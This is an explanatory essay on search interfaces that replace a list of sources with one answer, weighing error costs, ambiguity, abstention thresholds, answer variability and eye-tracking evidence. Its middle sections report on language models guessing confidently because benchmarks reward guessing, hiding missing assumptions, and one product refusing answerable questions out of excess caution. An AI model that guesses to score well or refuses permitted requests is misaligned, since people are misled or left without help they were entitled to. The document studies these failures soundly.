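# Single-answer voice and chat interfaces: what is at stake when one answer replaces a list of sources

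## What changes when a search returns one answer instead of a list?

Web search engines compare a query with an index of pages. For most of their history, they have returned a ranked list of links to separate pages, each with a title, a web address and a line or two of text. The user chooses which page to read. Since the mid-2010s, search companies have increasingly put a single written or spoken answer above that list or in place of it.

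Single answers come in several forms. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows in a box above its other results. Voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant answer spoken questions aloud. An AI Overview is a summary written by a language model, which Google shows above its search results with links. Answer engines such as Perplexity search the web and write one answer from what they find, usually with citations, and chatbots such as ChatGPT do much the same when they search.

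All of these save the person some reading. The company also takes over the work of choosing a source, comparing it with others and, in the newer forms, wording the answer.

### One question, four interfaces

In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues put 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google and saved the results pages (*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, 2025). One question was "can a pregnant woman take alka seltzer?" Alka-Seltzer is a fizzy heartburn tablet that contains aspirin. Google showed both a featured snippet and an AI Overview for this question, and the two differed in an important way.

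Suppose the woman who asks sees only the ranked list of about ten links. Various publishers wrote the pages, Google's ranking system put them in order, and she chooses which to read and trust. Across the audit, the ordinary links led most often to health sites such as the NHS, Healthline and the Mayo Clinic, but 12% led to message boards, nearly all of them Reddit. She can tell which is which by looking at the web address.

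A featured snippet shows the searcher one passage, with a link to its source page, above the rest of the results. A publisher still wrote the words, but Google's software chose the page and the lines. The snippet for Alka-Seltzer first described an over-the-counter medicine for heartburn, then warned that pregnant patients should avoid an active ingredient unless their provider prescribes it.

When a smart speaker reads that snippet aloud, the words and who chose them stay the same, but she can't see the rest of the page. She may hear the source's name once, at the start. If she stops listening after the first sentence, she will have learned that Alka-Seltzer treats heartburn.

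Google's language model wrote the AI Overview from pages that Google's system picked. The overview began with "No", said that pregnant women should generally avoid the tablet, gave aspirin as the reason, and listed risks including premature birth and birth defects. It is arguably the better of the two answers because the verdict comes first. But it left out the exception for a prescription, at least in the part that Hu and colleagues reproduce, and they classed the pair as a mismatch. She still has links to follow, though the overviews in the audit had only about three each, compared with nearly ten on an ordinary results page. A chatbot also removes the list underneath, leaving her with the answer and any citations that come with it. There may be none if the chatbot replied without searching.

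### Extraction and synthesis

Search engines produce snippets and overviews differently. A snippet is a passage extracted from one page. The search engine ranks pages for the query as usual, then software looks among the top results for a passage that seems to answer the question, copies it word for word, and displays it with the page's title and link.

In *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019) examined roughly 163,000 featured snippets. About 70% held running text, 28% a list and 1.5% a table. Almost all came from the first ten results, but only 49% came from the site in first place. Choosing a snippet is therefore a separate decision from ranking the results, and users see what Google chose but not why.

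Synthesis means retrieving several pages and writing new text from them, and it has more steps:

1. The system turns the question into one or more searches.
2. It retrieves a set of pages and selects material from them.
3. It hands that material to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes new sentences.
5. The system attaches links to the pages that are supposed to support those sentences.

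Google also appears to check AI Overviews after generating them. Hu and colleagues found 157 that were in the code of the results page but hidden from view. Users saw either a short notice that no overview was available or nothing in its place. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and many of the hidden ones contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Holding back an answer is a form of abstention, which means that a system gives no single answer.

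A snippet is copied from a web page, so a reader who doubts it can open the page, find the same words and read them in context. A sentence in an AI Overview may not appear anywhere else, so checking it means reading the cited pages and judging whether they amount to the same claim. Hu and colleagues found that Google often rewords an overview when someone repeats the identical query, while snippets stay stable. But an overview can combine a verdict from one page with the reason for it from another, which a snippet can't do.

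### What a list leaves in view

The most obvious change is that users no longer see the alternatives. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) imagine someone at risk of losing their home who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages belong to state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organizations. A person who looks down the list learns what kinds of help exist, including some they had not thought to ask for. A paragraph that blends a few of those pages gives them a suggestion without showing the range of help available.

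The source can matter even when a question has a short factual answer. Shah and Bender's other example is a request for the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurer, and the caller may not know that. They could notice it from a list of ten results naming ten different organisations, but not from a single number.

A person who gets only one answer also has no reason to suspect that another source disagrees, whereas seeing two conflicting answers would show that there is something to find out. Hu and colleagues had 322 results pages that showed both a snippet and an overview, and the two were inconsistent on about a third of them. Most of the mismatches concerned numbers, such as the age at which babies can start on cereal. The two flatly contradicted each other in under 2% of the pairs. In one of these, the overview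 called feta cheese potentially unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe foods.

A synthesized answer could report disagreement among sources, and some do. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), a study of three answer engines, found that 19 of 21 participants complained of one-sided replies to opinionated questions, although the engines had retrieved pages with other views. A year later, Hu and colleagues asked Google whether things were "safe" or "unsafe" in pregnancy, and the overviews showed no significant tendency to lean the way the question did. The results don't really conflict, because one study covered contested opinions and the other medical advice, but they suggest that the fault lies in particular systems rather than in synthesis itself.

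Finally, a list of ten links shows that there are several candidates and that somebody has to choose among them. A spoken reply gives no sign that there were other candidates or that software picked this one, so this loss is harder to notice than the others.

A list only makes these things available. Someone who always reads only the first result gets little from the other nine.

### From snippets to chatbots

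Google was already showing featured snippets in 2014, the year Amazon began selling the Echo smart speaker. Google Home followed in 2016 and used featured snippets as one source of its spoken replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and by mid-2025 they had reached more than 200 countries. AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search in which the generated answer is the main result. According to PPC Land, Google first released it as an experiment in March 2025, opened it to all US users in May and expanded it widely abroad in October. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience.

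These interfaces now have very large audiences. According to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode 1 billion in June 2026, though Google has not disclosed how many people use both. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, has more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure DoNews repeated in December 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that people with several accounts or devices may inflate that count. None of these figures separates spoken from typed questions.

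### Three early warnings

Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines for years, gave the worry its best-known name in 2017, in Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem*. He argued that Google would draw criticism even for listing a false page among ten results, but that putting the page in a box at the top, or having a speaker read it out, expresses unearned confidence in it. His examples were political conspiracy theories, one of them with a news report debunking it a little further down the same page. He estimated that snippets appeared on 15% of some five billion daily searches, or about 750 million a day, far more than people could vet.

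Sullivan still saw a use for single answers. He described standing at the refrigerator, wondering whether his guinea pig could eat grapes, and getting the answer from Google Home without having to find his phone. He thought Google could drop the answer box for typed searches, where ten results were available anyway, and keep the single answer for speech, where it helps most. This conclusion is awkward because people also have the least to check an answer against when they hear it spoken.

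In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2020) turned the complaint into a general trade-off. They describe search engines as first compiling sources that matched a query, then recommending a single source, and finally extracting the answer from it. According to the summary of a talk by Martin Potthast in the seminar report *Conversational Search* (2020), users gain speed and convenience in exchange for a risk of errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning a narrower range of possible answers to consider before settling on one.

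A single answer can omit important context even when it is correct. Someone who asks which side to sleep on in pregnancy and gets a correct reply may still never learn how strong the evidence is or what the exceptions are. Matthias Hagen told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that the answer to most questions is "It depends", and Benno Stein argued that even perfect technology would not produce perfect answers. This seems right for advice and contested subjects, but it is much less convincing for simple factual questions, such as the height of Mount Fuji.

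Shah and Bender's argument starts from what people use search for. Looking up a fact is one use. People also search to learn their way around a subject, to compare options by criteria of their own, or to work out what they should be asking. Shah and Bender were responding to proposals from Google researchers for a system that would answer questions as a human expert does, and they gave three reasons why it would leave people less room to manoeuvre:

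- An answer sounds more final than a set of pointers. It can also endorse a bad premise, as when someone asks which language is the ugliest and gets the name of one.
- Blending several sources hides the range among them.
- Language models can produce false statements, which send the person down a dead end.

Parts of this are out of date. Shah and Bender wrote that language models are not built to handle arithmetic or reasoning about time, but today's models routinely do both. They also had in mind systems whose generated text had no dependable link to the pages it cited. Current answer engines retrieve pages before they write, which makes that link more dependable, though still imperfect. A chatbot in 2026 can also ask callers which insurer they have before giving out a nurse's number, something Shah and Bender thought would take "science-fiction level advances". The first two reasons hold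 up better because they concern what the person can see and would apply even to an accurate system.

### The case for the direct answer

People ask questions to get answers, and reading ten pages takes time. Search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the results page already held what the person needed. Emily Bender, a sharp critic of replacing lists of sources with single answers, told MIT Technology Review that she keeps a Google Assistant in her kitchen to convert units in recipes. The Google researchers whom she and Shah criticised described their aim as "providing human expert quality answers to information needs". Stated that way, the aim is hard to object to, since people expect an expert such as a pharmacist to answer their questions directly.

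Google bases its case for AI search on how people use it. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of AI Mode that "people love it", according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, whose reporter admits to having installed a browser extension that hides AI Overviews. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that in October 2026 Pichai credited AI features with the strongest growth in searches in five years and said that questions in AI Mode run about three times as long as traditional ones.

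Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews are largely people who searched Google and found one at the top of the page. People may be searching more because they like the answers, or because the first answer didn't settle their question. The longer questions are stronger evidence, since they suggest people now ask for things they would never have tried to put into keywords. Using a chatbot is also a real choice, because a person has to open one. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by EconoTimes, 49% of US adults had used a chatbot and 24% used one every day.

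Stein also conceded that convenience appeals to people. He said that those who never reach the second page of results will not want to read competing arguments either. If he is right, a single answer should be compared with the list as people actually use it, which may offer much less protection than its defenders describe.

### Impact, trust and accountability

Arguments about single answers tend to treat three questions as one. The impact of errors is how much harm a wrong reply about Alka-Seltzer does, given how many people receive it and what they might otherwise have read. Trust is about whether the woman who asked believes the reply, whether she looks any further, and whether she would have looked further with a list. Accountability is about who must answer for the mistake. With a ranked list, the obvious candidate is the publisher of the page. With a snippet, the publisher wrote the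 words and Google chose them, and with an AI Overview, Google's own model wrote them.

Progress on one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A more accurate overview may give people less reason to check it, and it doesn't settle who owes the woman an explanation when it is wrong.

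## Why can an error in a single answer cost more than an error in a list?

How much harm wrong answers do depends on how many people ask, how often the answer they meet first is wrong, and how many of them accept it. Multiplying the three gives a rough count:

people misled = questions asked × error rate × acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of people shown a wrong answer who believe it or act on it without finding the mistake. Unless they come from a named study, the numbers in this section are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

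### Counting the people misled

Suppose a million people each make one search and get a ranked list. The top result is wrong for 10% of them, and 60% of those people accept it. The other 40% notice something odd or read a second page, and find the mistake. So 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60,000 people accept a wrong result.

Now suppose a single answer replaces the list and is wrong just as often, but 90% of people accept it when it is wrong because they have nothing beside it to compare it with. The number of errors people accept rises to 90,000, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

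A single answer can mislead fewer people than a list, even though nearly everyone believes it, if it is wrong less often. In this example, its error rate must be below about 6.7% (0.10 × 0.60 / 0.90), a third lower than the list's 10%. In general, the single answer's error rate must be lower than the list's error rate multiplied by the list's acceptance rate and divided by the single answer's acceptance rate.

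Much of the disagreement about single answers is about that ratio. If list users accept 80% of wrong top results because they rarely look further, the single answer breaks even at an error rate of 8.9% and needs to be only slightly more accurate. Benno Stein had this situation in mind when he doubted that people would read competing arguments.

A lower error rate can also lead people to accept more of the wrong answers that remain. If a company cuts its error rate from 10% to 7%, but people then accept 90% of wrong answers instead of 60%, the number of people misled per million answers rises from 60,000 to 63,000. Each person was right to trust the answers more because they had become more accurate, but that trust grew a little more than the improvement justified.

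The formula leaves out some things that favour the single answer, such as the time people spend reading and the risk that they doubt a correct page and then believe a worse one.

It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Estimating harm from the number of people misled requires weighting each mistake by its severity, which can reverse the result. Suppose 900,000 of the million questions are casual and 100,000 are about health, and a mistake has a weight of 1 on a casual question and 20 on a health question. Suppose also that the single answer does better than the list on casual questions and slightly worse on health questions.

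| | Casual questions | Health questions | People misled | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, 60% accept | 10% wrong, 54,000 misled | 10% wrong, 6,000 misled | 60,000 | 174,000 |
| Single answer, 90% accept | 4% wrong, 32,400 misled | 12% wrong, 10,800 misled | 43,200 | 248,400 |

The single answer's overall error rate is 4.8%, well below the break-even point, and it misleads far fewer people than the list does. It still does more harm, because its errors are concentrated on the questions where a wrong answer is most harmful. An average error rate is therefore not enough to judge whether a system is safer than the list it replaced.

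### When a question has several meanings

For many searches, the right answer depends on what the person meant. *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the query "Flash", which could refer to Adobe's video player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in England.

Suppose a query has three possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A system that gives one answer should choose the most likely meaning, but even a flawless answer will help only the 60% of people who meant that. A list can include an entry for each meaning. If 60% of those who need the second entry read that far, and 40% of those who need the third do, the list helps 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 82% of people.

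A list helps more people than a single answer only if its results are varied, and the classic theory of search doesn't guarantee that. The probability ranking principle holds that a search engine serves people best by ranking documents in order of their probability of being relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle is valid only under certain assumptions, and that its main weakness is that it considers each document independently of the rest. If 60% of people searching for "Flash" want the video player, ten good pages about the player can each have a higher probability of relevance than any page about the village. A list that follows the principle strictly could fill up with those ten pages and help no more people than a single answer would.

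Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, pointed out that if a search engine ranks pages by their probability of relevance and misjudges what the person wants, it will be wrong in the same way all the way down the page. They proposed instead maximising the chance that at least one of the top results is relevant. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so their method fills the list one place at a time, each time assuming that every page already chosen was irrelevant. On standard test queries, it found at least one relevant document more often than ranking by probability did. The lists also became more varied, although the method didn't explicitly reward variety.

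Agrawal and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, put the idea into a formula. For each meaning, take the chance that every page shown fails someone who has that meaning in mind. Subtract it from one, multiply by the probability of the meaning, and add up the results:

P(at least one useful result) = Σ P(meaning) × [1 − Π (1 − V)]

V is the chance that a given page satisfies a person who has that meaning in mind, and the product Π runs over all the pages shown. Suppose every page satisfies 90% of the people who want its subject. The first page about the most likely meaning adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A second page about the same meaning can help only the 10% of those people whom the first page didn't satisfy, so it adds 0.054. A page about the rarest meaning adds more, 0.09.

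The formula optimistically assumes that people look at every result shown. If only 10% of those who need the second result reach it, and only 5% of those who need the third result do, the list in the earlier example helps 63.5% of people instead of 82%.

Another example from Agrawal and colleagues is more encouraging for single answers. A query has two equally likely meanings. One page satisfies everyone who intends the first meaning, another satisfies everyone who intends the second, and a third covers both and satisfies 80% of each group. The two specialised pages are the best choice when there is room for two results, but the page that covers both is best when there is room for only one. A search engine that extracts its answer can use such a page only if it exists, while a language model can write a combined answer, such as "If you mean the village, …; if you mean the video player, …"

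When language models answer an ambiguous question, they rarely point out the ambiguity. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked a detail needed to tell what they referred to. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Wrong answers to these questions expressed doubt about as often as wrong answers to complete questions, so the wording gave readers little sign that a detail was missing.

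How much this matters depends on how often people ask ambiguous questions. *Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) reports that several studies estimated that about 16% of web searches are ambiguous. Many more are underspecified. Someone who searches for "james bond" clearly means the secret agent, but might want the books, the films or the games. Those estimates date from when searches were two or three words long. The longer questions that people now type into chatbots and AI Mode probably leave less to guess, but someone can still ask for a nurse advice line in a full sentence without mentioning their insurer.

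### When no answer is better than a guess

A system that isn't sure can also decline to answer. To see when it should, let a right answer be worth *b* to the person, let a wrong one cost *c*, and count no answer as zero. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive only when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is one half, and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be for a question about medicines in pregnancy, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an average value of 0.8*b* − 0.2 × 9*b* = −*b*, so giving it does as much harm, on average, as a right answer does good.

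The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input. The usual modern version assigns a penalty to refusing instead of a value to being right. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for refusing is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. According to the same paper, the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

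Counting no answer as zero suits a smart speaker, which leaves the person with nothing if it doesn't reply. On a screen, the person still has the links, and if those are worth *v*, the threshold rises to (*c* + *v*) / (*b* + *c*). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (*b* = *c*), and the links are worth 40% as much as a right answer, the system should answer only when its answer is at least 70% likely to be right, instead of 50%. This gives some support to Danny Sullivan's view that Google could drop the answer box for typed searches and keep the spoken answer. But *c* is the average harm to everyone who gets the wrong answer, including those who see that it's wrong. If people believe spoken answers more readily, *c* is higher for speech, which raises its threshold.

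Developers have had little reason to build systems that follow the rule, because following it lowers a system's score on most tests of language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula, this sets *c* to zero, so the threshold is also zero, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

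In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 70 correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 30 blank. The second guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76 to the first model's 70. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the second model would score only 52, and the first would still score 70.

Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The penalty is then 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, as in the medicine example. They also noted that letting a model search the web doesn't remove the problem, because a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

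Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual questions, scores a wrong answer below an abstention. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a penalty of 4, and therefore a confidence threshold of 0.8, to three commercial systems that answer from a fixed set of documents. All three were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, but the rate at which they declined ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. On 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, Google's system answered in 98% of trials and OpenAI's in 22%. Penalising errors moved first place from Google's system, which led on plain accuracy, to OpenAI's.

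Employees of CustomGPT.ai, which made the third system, wrote the paper, but their product had the lowest score under the penalty, although its gap to Google's was too small to be statistically reliable. It also abstained most often. Excessive caution can cause failures too. In pilot runs, a third of the product's failures were refusals to answer when the text it had retrieved contained the answer.

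Stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed almost nothing, so the increase came from the explicit option to abstain rather than the threshold. The paper also describes a 2026 case study by Kalai's group in which four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than a system that refused every question.

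The hard part of using the formula is estimating *p* well enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifying remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Even with the right threshold, an overconfident system can answer when it should have stayed silent, because its estimate of *p* is wrong.

### One mistake, a thousand readers

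Two systems can mislead the same number of people on average and still pose quite different risks. Suppose 1,000 people need the same fact, each consults a different source, and everyone believes what they read. If each source independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 people will be misled, and the number will nearly always fall between 36 and 64.

If all 1,000 people instead get one shared answer with the same 5% chance of error, there is a 95% chance that nobody goes wrong and a 5% chance that everybody does. The average number who go wrong is still 50, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, rises from about 7 people to about 218.

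Each person's risk of a wrong answer is 5% either way, but the difference matters once people rely on each other. With separate sources, a person who mentions a wrong fact to a friend has a 95% chance of hearing something different, whereas with a shared answer the friend will confirm the mistake. If the 1,000 people voted on what was true, separate sources would almost never produce the wrong result, while the shared answer would produce it 5% of the time. However, a shared mistake is easier to correct, because a company can fix one answer for everyone at once, while nobody is in a position to track down 50 separate errors.

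Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with identical crops that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even without a catastrophic failure. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor that supplies both. The shared ranking is more accurate, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. Yet under fairly mild conditions, there are cases where both firms would hire better people on average if they both used their own, less accurate rankings.

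This happens because the two firms can't hire the same person. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second gets the next name on a list that may contain mistakes. With a separate ranking, it would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates, which under the paper's conditions is worth more than the vendor's small advantage in accuracy.

That theorem doesn't apply to most factual questions, because the people asking them aren't competing. A correct answer about the height of Mount Fuji is no less useful when someone else has it too. The theorem could apply when people ask a chatbot which plumber to call or which flat to rent, since only one of them can have the first choice. Even there the losses may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem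 to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it did not settle the question for other models. The argument's simpler warning about correlated failure does apply to search, but it depends on people really getting the same answer.

### How much do the answers vary?

The same question often doesn't get the same answer, at least not word for word. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 100 queries twice at the same moment and compared the sources returned. They also altered 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by turning "what is" into "what's" or adding a question mark. Their overlap score runs from 0 (no sources in common) to 1 (identical lists) and gives more weight to sources near the top.

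| | Same query run twice | Query slightly reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |

When the sources changed, the text tended to change too. The correlation between the two was 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini.

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found similar instability in Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT. Sielinski, who works for the firm IQRush, sent each engine the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The websites the engines cited varied considerably from run to run. The cited pages had barely changed, so most of the variation came from the engines.

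These results weaken the idea that a single answer exposes everyone to the same errors. They also show that the contrast with the ranked list was exaggerated. Google's ordinary results were the most consistent of the three, so people who typed the same query and clicked the top link were already sharing a source and any mistakes in it.

However, both studies measured sources or wording, not accuracy. Two overviews can cite different pages and make the same mistake. Several citations can also suggest wider agreement than there is. Hours before a boxing match, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that declared Jake Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

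The shared-error argument requires only a weak correlation between people's errors. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the number of people who are wrong is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were independent, where *n* is the number of people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is about 101, and the standard deviation rises from 7 people to 69. The risk of a mass error would disappear only if answers varied almost completely, in substance as well as wording.

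Variation also makes errors harder to catch. If a system gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in twenty, engineers who follow up on a user's report may type in the same question and get a good answer. They would have to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error, and after a repair they would need about as many clean runs to be reasonably confident that it had worked. A featured snippet stays much the same from one search to the next, so one search is usually enough to find the error or check the repair.

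Because replies can vary, the person asking can check one in a few seconds by asking again in different words. If the second reply contradicts the first, at least one of them is wrong. Two matching replies prove much less, since a system can make the same mistake twice.

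## Do people check further, with a list or with an answer?

Rewording a question or opening a second page takes little time, but it protects only the people who do it. The acceptance rates in the last section, 60% for a list and 90% for a single answer, were only examples. Eye tracking, search logs and browsing records give some idea of what the real rates might be, although they show what people look at and open rather than what they end up believing.

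### Where people look in a list

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google for ten tasks, such as finding out where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked on the first far more. Before clicking on the top result, they had looked at the second in 57% of cases and at the third in 30%. The tracker missed some glances, so the true figures are probably a little higher, but in roughly four cases out of ten the students chose the top result without looking at the one directly below.

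Position bias is the tendency to look at, click and trust the first result because it comes first. Clicks alone can't prove that it exists, since people would also favour the top result if Google usually put the best page there. So for a second group of students, the researchers used software between the browser and Google to secretly swap the top two results for some and reverse the whole page for others. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

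Students with reversed pages scanned more results, clicked less often, and clicked further down the page, at position 4.03 on average, compared with 2.66 for students who saw the normal order. This made up for only part of the reordering. If they had chosen the same pages as the other students, the average would have been about 8.3, because Google's best results were now at the bottom. Joachims and colleagues also found that students favoured highly ranked links even over more relevant ones they had looked at.

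Bing Pan, from the same team, led *In Google We Trust* (2007). It found that people were more likely to click on high-ranked results even when independent judges had rated those results the least relevant on the page, according to a summary in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023).

The 2005 experiment was very small. Only 16 students in the second group produced usable eye-tracking data, and five of them saw reversed pages. The basic link between rank and clicks has held up in much larger samples, but it is less clear how much that link reflects trust.

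### Do people believe the top result?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested that directly in three online experiments with 3,196 people. Participants saw a page of ten results for a question about Covid-19, such as whether the vaccines were safe for children, with the accurate results in random order. They clicked the result they would choose to answer the question, then rated their trust in one or more of the results on a five-point scale.

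Each step down the page cut the odds of a click by about 16%, but people rated an accurate result as equally trustworthy wherever it appeared, whether or not they had clicked on it. This suggests that people click on the top result largely to save effort, and that *In Google We Trust* is a slightly misleading title. Williams-Ceci and colleagues point out that Pan's group measured confidence in Google's ordering, not belief in what the pages said.

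Some of the pages also had a false result in one of the top three positions, and only 2.6% of the people who saw one clicked on it. This was an easy test of how well a list protects people. The researchers had picked the results that people in a pilot study most often recognised as false, and in the third experiment they wrote blatant ones, such as a claim that Covid was a hoax. In the first experiment, 85% of participants supported vaccination. Everyone also had to scroll to the bottom of the page, which few people do at home. The experiments show that people can reject an obvious falsehood when better results surround it. A wrong dose or an outdated age limit on a respectable-looking page is much harder to spot.

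Checking further can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged whether recent news articles were true. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before deciding, which made them more likely to believe the false articles, by about a fifth in the first experiment. Data from a browser extension showed that the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. When a false story is new, few sites may have debunked it yet, and a search can return mostly sites that repeat it.

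An extra page can confirm a mistake instead of helping the reader catch it, which matters for the acceptance rate. Recent false news is probably an especially bad case, while a question about heartburn tablets in pregnancy leads to much better pages.

### Leaving without a click

When an answer appears at the top of the page, people click less. The difficulty is working out what a missing click means.

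Good abandonment means leaving a search satisfied without clicking. In a search log, it looks the same as several worse outcomes that also end without a click. One woman reads the AI Overview about Alka-Seltzer, learns that she should avoid it, and closes the page. Another reads only the first line of the featured snippet, learns that the tablet treats heartburn, and closes the page too. A third finds nothing useful and gives up without clicking.

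In 2011, Chilton and Teevan's *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page* tried to tell some of these apart, using a week of Bing logs containing more than 200 million queries. Bing was already answering some queries directly, in boxes for things such as weather, definitions and exchange rates. People clicked on the dictionary box about a third as often as on the average box, and they also clicked on the ordinary results below it about a third as often as usual. Chilton and Teevan called this cannibalisation and took it as a sign that the definition had met the need.

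Boxes giving a plain fact, such as an actor's height, were an exception. People hardly ever clicked on them, but clicked on the results beneath them more than average. The box may have answered the wrong question, or people may have wanted more than the fact. Earlier research that Chilton and Teevan cite is just as hard to interpret. One study found that only 10% of search sessions ending without a click were likely to have succeeded, while another found that nearly half of abandoned queries had returned an answer that could have satisfied the person.

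They suggested watching whether people come back. Someone who triggers the weather box every morning presumably finds it useful. But repeat use can only indicate satisfaction, and someone who believed a wrong answer is also satisfied, at least until the error causes a problem.

### What the answer does to people's attention

A laboratory study can get a little closer, because the researchers know whether the answer was good. Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, asked 30 people to find the answers to 20 questions. Some participants got ten ordinary results, and others got the same results with a short passage above them. The passage was useful for half the questions. For the other half, it was on the right topic but didn't answer the question.

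With only the list, people left without clicking in 1.7% of sessions. A useful answer raised that to 14.2%, and a useless one to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 5% may reflect misplaced trust. That is possible, but 5% is six sessions out of 120, compared with two for the list. The useless passages were also unhelpful rather than false, so they gave people no wrong answer to believe. Participants seemed to notice the difference, since they spent 9.5 seconds reading a useful passage and 6.5 seconds reading a useless one.

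People clicked on 2.4 results per question with the list alone and 1.6 with a useful answer. Both numbers are much higher than in ordinary browsing, as expected when people are paid to find answers and their eye movements are tracked.

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, repeated the exercise with AI Overviews and 36 participants, and compared the results with those of Wu and colleagues:

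| Share of viewing time on the results page | List only | Useful short answer above the list | AI Overview above the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | none shown | 50% | 59% |
| First result | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Second result | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Third result | 16% | 5% | 4% |

The first result below an AI Overview got about as much attention as the fourth or fifth result in a plain list. The overview's length doesn't seem to explain this, because people also spent more time per word on the overview than on any result. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from different people looking at different pages several years later, and Allawati and colleagues had no list-only group. They also removed the source links from the overviews because the eye-tracking equipment couldn't handle them, so participants who wanted to check a claim had to use the list.

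Some participants checked further. Participants spent about a third of their viewing time on the ordinary results, and eight of the 33 who answered written questions mentioned the need to check the summaries. One participant who trusted the summary still reported double-checking it against the ordinary results.

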